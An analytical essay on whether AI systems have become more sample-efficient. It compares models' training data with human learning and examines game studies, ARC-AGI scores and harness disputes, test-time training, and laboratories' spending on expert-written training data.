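A laboratory with enough text but limited compute would lose by adopting most of these methods. At the rates in the table above, the compute needed for q0's tenfold saving in data could instead train a model on about six times as much fresh text. Ensembles also use more compute for every answer unless the developer distils them. Some improvements, such as stronger weight decay, need no extra compute, but they help mainly when a model sees the same text many times, so developers had little reason to look for them while they could collect more text.

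Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla proportions, four times the compute requires twice the text, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly doubles each year. Training methods that needed a tenth as much text would offset about three and a half years of that growth, if the saving held at large scale. Laboratories can also use their extra compute for reinforcement learning or run-time search, which may delay the need to use text more efficiently.

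The claim that sample efficiency has hardly improved is false in general. Atari agents now need hundreds of times less practice than DQN did, and GPT-BERT outperformed GPT-2 with less text and less compute. But the claim could still be true of pretraining for the largest systems, because most of the evidence of improvement comes from small models and from methods that large developers have had little reason to use.

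The savings in language are also small compared with the remaining gap between models and children. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that large language models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a child. Even if q0's 12.9-fold saving carried over in full, such models would still need roughly 80 to 800 times as much as a child.

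## Comparisons with human learners

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, put the gap between models and people much higher than Warstadt and colleagues did, at close to a million-fold for language. This was the original title of his June essay, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released in a narrated version eleven days later. His argument has four steps:

1. Sample efficiency is one way to define intelligence.
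2. People learn from thousands to millions of times less data than AI models do.
3. Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain can't explain the difference.
4. People must therefore learn in a fundamentally different way.

These steps describe the gap at a single moment, so they can't support Patel's separate doubt about whether sample efficiency has improved.

### Words, driving and robots

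For the word count, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million. This is probably too high. Patel's rate implies nearly 12 million words a year, while Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites an estimate that young children hear a few million a year from adults.

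Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each token counts as one word, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as many words as a person, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that Knoche lists for open models have about 40 trillion tokens, or 200,000 times as many as a person gets.

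However, the two learners don't end up with the same skills. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, points out that language models remember far more facts than any person. A fair ratio would compare how much data each learner needs to reach the same level of a given skill. The BabyLM contest does this for grammar, and a model trained on 100 million words scored within a few points of people.

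Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. We can roughly check this by comparing hours. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo, or 70 times the teenager's total, and 330 million hours for Tesla, or 3,600 times the teenager's total.

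Patel's range therefore fits Tesla, but it fits Waymo only if we include its billions of simulated miles. Neither total measures how much driving the companies used for training. A driverless car must also be much more reliable than a learner with 20 hours of practice.

Patel says that a person can learn to operate a robot arm or humanoid remotely within hours, while AI models still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. But the person only has to learn the controls, because they already know how objects behave and what the task requires. A million hours of demonstrations equals about 11 childhoods of waking experience, so counting the person's earlier experience narrows the gap considerably. The gap remains, and can't be expressed as a ratio, because the robots still can't do these tasks.

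### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Humans are born with some innate structure. Evolution may have done for people what pretraining does for a model, and if so, a fair comparison of how much training each needs would include evolution.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold trained weights. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because 3 billion letters at two bits each make 750 megabytes.

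But a short description can greatly reduce the data needed for learning if it describes the right things. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning happens within a lifetime. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimised by evolution, and that a language model's design probably reflects far fewer.

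Curiosity is an example of a compact goal that might help. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that random play seldom finds them. Agent57, which rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the Atari collection, including this one, but it needed a lot of practice.

If evolution supplied learning rules and goals, the objection supports Patel's conclusion, because people would then have a better learning algorithm, even though an enormous search produced it. Knoche adds that AI developers might have to use a lot of compute to recreate what evolution found.

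### What the senses add

Children receive much more than words. Patel estimates that counting sight, hearing and the other senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood.

Knoche gets a far larger number by estimating how much information the eyes send to the brain. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second for each nerve fibre, and each human eye has about a million fibres. Because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, he counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives 12 million bits a second. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

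The ratio depends almost entirely on which of these estimates we use:

| What counts as the person's data | Data for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, by comparison |
|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 200,000 times as much |
| All senses by adulthood, taken as 100 billion tokens | 400 times as much |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12 | One fifteenth as much |

Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same point about deafblind people and estimates that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual.

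This is a strong objection to counting bits from the eyes. If people can lose nearly all of those bits and still think as well, most of the bits can't be essential to general intelligence. But the objection doesn't show that the senses contribute nothing. A blind child still hears, moves and handles objects, and, unlike a language model in pretraining, can choose what to explore next.

Researchers can test how much can be learned from a child's experience by training a network on similar data. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on video and speech recorded from one child's point of view, to see whether it could learn which words go with which objects. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, a later study of such models, also cites work by Huebner and colleagues, whose networks learned some grammar and word meaning from speech addressed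 to children.

These experiments show that fairly ordinary networks can learn parts of language from realistic amounts of data. To measure the remaining gap, researchers would also have to test how much the children had learned from the same experience.

### Learning a skill on top of earlier experience

Knoche's main objection is that people already have years of relevant learning when they start a new skill. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps by making a simple platform game hard to understand. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces the player could stand on, and made similar objects look different. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became almost random. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program that started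 without human expectations.

Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster in that game. The true benefit was probably larger, because the players still understood space, objects, and cause and effect.

Patel replies that pretrained models also start with earlier knowledge, yet still need a vast amount of practice for each new skill. He says each skill takes hundreds of human experts to write examples, marking schemes and explanations. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it thousands of times.

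This is his most important reply, because it compares two learners who both have an education. But his evidence is mostly about what laboratories buy, such as the work of the experts sought in the job listings he describes. A laboratory may hire hundreds of experts because it wants reliable work on every variety of a task and can spread the cost over billions of uses. Measuring how many examples a model needs would require training it on fewer and fewer until the skill disappeared.

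In-context learning is a possible counterexample. According to Knoche, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggested that in such cases the model may only be recalling something from its training. It cited models' poor performance on ARC-AGI puzzles, but models have since become much better at them.

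### Driving and the size of the network

The two sides disagree about the example of learning to drive even when both count earlier experience. Byrnes proposes a fair test in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in simulations, videos and books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive like a person this way. If one could, he reasons, Waymo and Tesla would already have used it, because it would be much easier than their current methods.

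Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but he also thinks the car's computer is too small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of the Atari agent EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

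If "two years" means continuous driving, it is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times the teenager's practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life.

A small onboard computer may limit how well a car drives, but it is a weaker explanation for why the car needs so much training data. If a brain-sized network could learn to drive from little data, a company could train one in a data centre and distil it into a smaller network for the car, although the smaller one might lose some skill.

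Scaling laws for language imply that increasing a network's size can only slightly reduce the data it needs, but they describe models trained in the usual way. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that the brain combines a huge network with a different kind of training, which makes large adjustments while learning from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of examples. If this is right, network size could matter much more than the scaling laws suggest. It would also support Patel's view that people learn differently.

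### People and machines in the same games

A more direct approach is to give people and machines the same unfamiliar task. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did this with 300 people and 90 simple video games in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so players had to work out what each one did. The researchers compared people with their own program, EMPA, and with DDQN, an improved version of DQN, which learned from scratch.

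They measured

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. Efficiency here is the fraction of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. The median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, an efficiency of at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third, an efficiency of at most 0.4 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032. The median person was therefore at least 1,500 times as efficient.

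DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 games, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

EMPA had a lot of knowledge built in. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it assumed the world contains things like walls, projectiles and agents that chase or flee. It considered only 14 kinds of interaction, such as collecting, destroying and teleporting, all taken from the language the games are written in. It then searched for the rules that best explained its observations, and planned ways to touch objects it hadn't yet tested. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this planned exploration with mostly random exploration, EMPA failed in many games.

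This result weakens Patel's argument from the genome. A description of objects and interactions takes up very little space, yet it helped EMPA learn up to thousands of times more efficiently than DDQN. The result doesn't show that the same approach would work outside games that fit the description. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open whether a machine could learn such knowledge from experience instead.

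Pretrained language models are a partial test of that possibility. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models games of the same kind, described in text that named objects only by colour. They compared the models with 32 people who had learned the games in a brain scanner. The models could learn only from the record of play in their context.

The models took about as many steps as people to get their first wins. Botos and colleagues measured how far each learner's pattern of steps was from the human pattern on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means identical. The closest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28, compared with 0.49 for EMPA and more than 3 for the two agents that had to learn from scratch.

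But those figures cover only levels the learner won. People solved 75% of levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%. The conditions also differed, since people moved on after 60 seconds while a model had to win twice before advancing. People became quicker after their first win, needing a median of 32 steps for each further win, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Smaller models often repeated their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

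The models may also have read about similar games during pretraining, and their instructions included general hints about such games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce this advantage by using 20 newly written text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and students and agents had the same number of attempts, either five or ten.

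| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from first attempts to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The best student had a higher top score than any agent, but the leading agents had higher top scores than most students. Li and colleagues picked the top students in each game after seeing their scores, so their results overstate how well a typical student did. The leading agents did especially well where they could write programs to work out a rule, while the top students did better where success required a new strategy. People also varied their actions more than agents did. After a bad attempt, they set a new personal best on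 the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

The size of the gap between human and machine learners also depends on which people we choose, because people differ widely. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Cédric Colas and colleagues gave people ten lives in each of ten games, and the median participant solved nine of the games. In a game that required testing combinations of objects, a quarter of participants worked systematically and did about as well as the researchers' model, while 40% could not solve two levels.

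### Whether the gap has narrowed

Changes in the ratio of a model's training data to a person's wouldn't show whether learning has improved. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022 and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, so the ratio to a person's 200 million words rose from 7,000 to 180,000. That doesn't mean learning became 26 times less efficient, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text and got a better model.

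With the skill held fixed, the gap with human learners has narrowed for Atari agents and for small language models learning grammar. Results from the *Learn2Play Bench* games suggest that it may also have narrowed for trained models. With the same general-purpose software around them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 points from first attempts to last, and its GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained 22.2 with OpenAI's own Codex software, so much of the difference may come from how well the model suited the software.

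The game studies from 2021 and 2026 appear to show a much larger change, from a gap of a hundredfold or more in most games to rough equality on the levels that models solve. But DDQN started untrained, while the 2026 models had already trained on trillions of tokens. The rough equality holds only when we count just the steps taken in the new game, and people still need far less data if we include those tokens.

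There is still no direct evidence about pretraining at the frontier. Patel argues that rivals catch up quickly because data are easy to copy, but this is only indirectly relevant. A direct test would be to train a current model design on smaller and smaller samples of the text available in 2020 until it only just matched GPT-3.

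## Tests of adaptation to unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI tests give trained models tasks that, ideally, neither the models nor their developers have seen. They grew out of a 2019 paper by Chollet that defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs them. The scores do not account for the trillions of tokens a model used in pretraining, so they can support the claim that trained models have become better at learning, but they provide no evidence about whether pretraining has become more efficient.

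### Puzzles with examples and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be to fill every space fully enclosed by a green outline with yellow.

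ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. A puzzle might include a key that assigns a different colour to shapes with one, two or three holes, and the solver has to notice the key and use it to colour other shapes. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

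The third version, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the public game tu93, the player has to discover how to move through a maze, and then how its guards and moving patrols behave. Later levels combine elements from earlier ones. The foundation made 135 games and published 25 of them. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

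The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a visual harness for such games, gives the official rule for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is roughly the median number taken by people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number, so a completed level scores at least 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

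Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k,

game score = the smaller of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score on the first level, and so on. A system that completes three of five levels at the human pace gets 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

This measures sample efficiency, because each action gives the player one new observation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, expressed the hope that it would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. But thinking does not count under this rule, so a system can consider thousands of moves before it makes one, much as some Atari agents practise inside a learned model.

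A score of 100% is also a higher standard than it sounds. The foundation had ten people try each game and accepted those that at least two people finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Scores since 2025

Frontier models went from scoring near zero on ARC-AGI-2 to scoring above 90% in little more than a year. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took less than six months.

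| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best verified result | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own figure | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
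| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The 95.0% figure comes from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize warns that developers' own figures often rely on different tasks and prompts from verified ones, so the last increase on ARC-AGI-2 may not be a real gain. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for that model.

A score of 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 is close to total failure. In a game with six levels, completing only the easy first level at the human pace earns 1/21, or 4.8%. A system would average 0.50% if it did this in about one game in ten and scored zero in the others. At launch, the foundation used a stricter human baseline, the second-best of ten players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% under that rule. The rule change was far too small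 to explain the later rise in scores.

### The dispute over the harness

All the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness shows the model each new grid, passes on the model's actions, and determines which parts of earlier turns the model can still see.

The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model kept a record of its moves and any notes in its visible replies, but lost the oldest part once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued that the model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. They changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

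The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted settings of this kind because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and offers them to every customer. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. The foundation had good reason to exclude them, since a harness that Duke University researchers built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

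The foundation now reports results from both the standard harness and one that uses the provider's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the 55 hidden games, with the approximate cost of each full run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
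| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted 99.9% is therefore the best of several runs with the provider's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison between those models is 62.7% against 7.8%.

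The provider's harness seems more appropriate for comparing the model with people, because human players also remember why they made their earlier moves. The weights are the same with either harness, so the difference in scores comes from how much the model can retain during a game. Some earlier models may also have scored badly because they could retain too little. But better memory can't explain the whole advance, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with its reasoning retained, even on public games that were easier than the hidden ones Astra played.

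### Whether more run-time search explains the rise

The cost of reaching a given score on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen sharply. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares two models that scored 75%. OpenAI's o3-preview, from December 2024, cost about $200 per puzzle, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49 eleven months later. Cheaper tokens could explain part of this 400-fold fall, but more search can't explain any of it, because searching harder wouldn't lower the cost of reaching the same score.

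At any one time, however, more spending tends to go with higher scores. On ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, ARC Prize reported 24% for the competition winner at $0.20 per puzzle and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20. A system from the company Poetiq, which used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly, scored 54% at $30. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% at a "negligible" cost, according to Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Extra search therefore seems to have let developers reach some scores before better models reached them cheaply.

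The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. With the provider's harness, Astra scored almost as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. This doesn't necessarily rule out long reasoning as the cause of its score, because Astra could still work things out in its visible replies. It was also still processing a great deal of text, and the run without reasoning cost about a third more. At high effort, Astra cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

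Trial and error within the games can't explain Astra's scores. At maximum effort with the provider's harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human players had little reason to save actions, because the foundation paid a $5 bonus for finishing a game, however many actions it took. Even so, Astra's results contrast with those of a 2025 preview competition. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by training a small network to predict which actions would change the screen and then trying many of them. The runner-up scored 6.71% by building a map of the game states it had visited.

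Systems that search for programs show how search can reduce the experience needed to learn a task. The idea is to write a program that reproduces the observations so far, correct it when a prediction fails, and use it to plan. The best entry in the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In later systems, a language model writes the programs. One of them, SOAR, also trains the model on its own attempts, so later searches start from better guesses. *Schema* (2026) applies program search to ARC-AGI-3.

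Astra did something similar without being told to. When the foundation gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for tu93, then added separate programs for combat and for the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is search, but searching through imagined moves helps only if the program has the right rules, which Astra had to infer from a few observations. EMPA, the program that Tsividis and colleagues tested against people, worked in much the same way, except that its designers supplied the list of possible rules.

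Better perception, rather than faster learning, could also explain part of the rise. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning, because models receive each screen as a table of numbers, while people see shapes. The foundation had rejected this explanation because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process its observations with Python code, which may have helped it find the objects.

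### Training on similar tasks

The foundation believes that training has weakened its first two tests, whether or not developers intended this. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train on the reasoning behind them. After a model has trained on millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle may closely resemble one of them even though nobody leaked it. By Chollet's formula, that resemblance lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the same score is weaker evidence of adaptation.

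*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as plain numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. The test uses these colour codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them, so the model had clearly been trained on ARC-AGI data. This is unsurprising, since many of the puzzles are public. The example doesn't show how much the training raised the model's score.

The third version makes this kind of preparation harder. Its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. They also compared games by trying to write one program that solved two of them, and considered the games too similar if that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. But developers can still invent practice games in the same format.

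That may have helped Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The foundation attributes the model's high score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests training on similar puzzles as another possible cause. It also reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

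Ning says this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is limited evidence, but we'd expect this pattern if part of the 30% came from preparation.

It is harder to judge how much preparation helped Astra. Astra also improved more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the text games of *Learn2Play Bench*, where practice on coloured grids would probably help little. But much of that difference may have come from the software around the models.

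*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) shows how far knowledge of particular games can replace adaptation. Bedi's company had a GPT-5.6 agent write manuals for the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% without the manuals and 96% with them. This is an extreme case, because the manuals described the same games Gemini played, but it illustrates why ARC Prize never counts public games in its official scores. Public results can also be a poor guide to hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entrant found checks on the public games unreliable for predicting the entry's score.

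### Learning from the input

A model with fixed weights can adapt through in-context learning, which none of these explanations describes. By the time a model reaches the fourth level of a game, its input contains the results of its earlier moves and whatever it concluded from them. Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game, it used a shorthand it had made up to record the lengths of several mechanisms, the position of each control and the order in which to use the controls.

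Reasoning makes in-context learning much more powerful on these tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models that answer immediately still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in pretraining. Models improved when they could write out their reasoning, which lets them propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had shown in 2023 that training can produce this kind of adaptation without human text. AdA, a transformer, acted in a simulated three-dimensional world where each task had its own rules about what happened when objects touched. It got several tries at each task, and training rewarded it for its results across all of them, so it learned to explore first and then use what it found. When DeepMind gave it new tasks with its weights fixed, it improved within a few tries, about as quickly as people did. But it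 needed training on tasks drawn from a pool of billions to learn this quickly, and it adapted better when that pool was larger and more varied.

### Changing the weights for a single puzzle

A model can also adapt by test-time training, which updates its weights on the examples in the task itself. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues described the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). It works in four steps:

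1. Take a puzzle with, say, three example pairs. Hide the answer to one pair and treat the other two as the examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. Rotate and reflect the grids. A square has eight such arrangements, counting the original, so three practice puzzles become 24. Swapping colours produces many more.
3. Train a small set of extra weights on these practice puzzles.
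4. Answer the real question several times, using different rotations and reflections, and choose the most common answer. Then discard the extra weights and start again with the next puzzle.

With test-time training, a language model of 8 billion parameters solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1's public validation puzzles, up to six times as many as the same kind of model solved without it. A competition entry that used the method scored 53.5% on the hidden puzzles that year, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 by combining test-time training with synthetic puzzles and a model of 4 billion parameters.

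Test-time training does help a model learn more from three examples, but it uses extra compute to make up for scarce data, as training for many passes over the same text does. The rotations and colour swaps also build in human knowledge of which changes leave a rule intact. Akyürek and colleagues found that the method worked well only if they first fine-tuned the model on similar tasks.

CompressARC removes that preparation by starting with an untrained network for each puzzle and training it only on that puzzle, to find the most compact description of its grids. ARC Prize, which gave it a paper award in 2025, reports that it solved at least a fifth of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built useful assumptions about grids into the network, but it still shows that a neural network can learn some new rules from a few examples with no other training data.

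### Whether in-context learning counts

People who treat the trained model as the learner see in-context learning as strong evidence against the efficiency claim. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median successful player needed. Six months earlier, models could do almost nothing in these games. On this view, the huge training run is comparable to evolution and childhood, so the amount of data it used matters less.

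Patel counts the training data too, so fast learning in a game doesn't remove the gap he describes. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a different objection, that models reason well only in fields that their training covered and where an automatic check could score their attempts. It says human reasoning has no such limits. That overstates the difference, because people were also far slower at a platform game when Dubey and colleagues disguised its familiar objects. The objection also predates Astra's results on the hidden games. The foundation has since called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation, while noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

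Sutton's objection would apply even to a model that adapted perfectly within every game, because in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. A model that has mastered the game tu93 has to learn it again in a new session unless someone has saved its notes.

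## How current systems are built, copied and updated

A model keeps nothing from a session unless someone saves it, so developers try to teach it customers' tasks before release. The amount they pay for this and the speed at which rivals catch up are both indirect evidence about how efficiently models learn. But companies act for many reasons, so their behaviour is harder to interpret than an experiment.

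### What laboratories buy

Laboratories pay experts in law, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems, write down their reasoning and write rules for grading answers. They also buy training environments, simulated settings where a model can practise. For example, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grading program would compare the table with a correct one.

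Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments or train models. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training on each task takes about $2,400 of compute.

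By those figures, a task can cost nearly as much to buy as to train on. But across a whole lab, compute costs far more than buying tasks. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from makers of AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

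| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' payments to Mercor | about $0.56 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic's training environments, as reportedly discussed | over $1 billion | Year from September 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use | at least $5.9 billion (estimate) | First half of 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute for research and development | about $19 billion (projection) | 2026 |

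If Anthropic spent at the rate it had discussed, it spent about 8% as much on environments as on this compute. Its total spending on data would be higher, since it also builds environments itself. Spending on experts is growing quickly too. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's annualised revenue doubled to $2 billion in four months, and that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending nearly quadrupled in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

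### Whether this spending shows that models learn poorly

Patel argues that systems that learned efficiently wouldn't need so many paid experts, but in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay he also explains why a laboratory might pay for them anyway. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time, whereas a trained model can serve billions of sessions.

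Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and spending on training environments at the rate it discussed would have taken only about 3% of that. Buying data can therefore be sensible even if a better way of learning is possible.

This reply doesn't fully answer Patel. A method that needed a tenth as many attempts at each task would also save compute, on which laboratories spend much more than they do on data. They have a strong reason to look for such a method, and their continued spending suggests they haven't found one that removes the need for expert data.

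Rising spending on data is weak evidence about whether sample efficiency has improved, because better learning could also increase spending. If models now learn more from each task than they used to, tasks are a better investment, and a laboratory may buy more of them.

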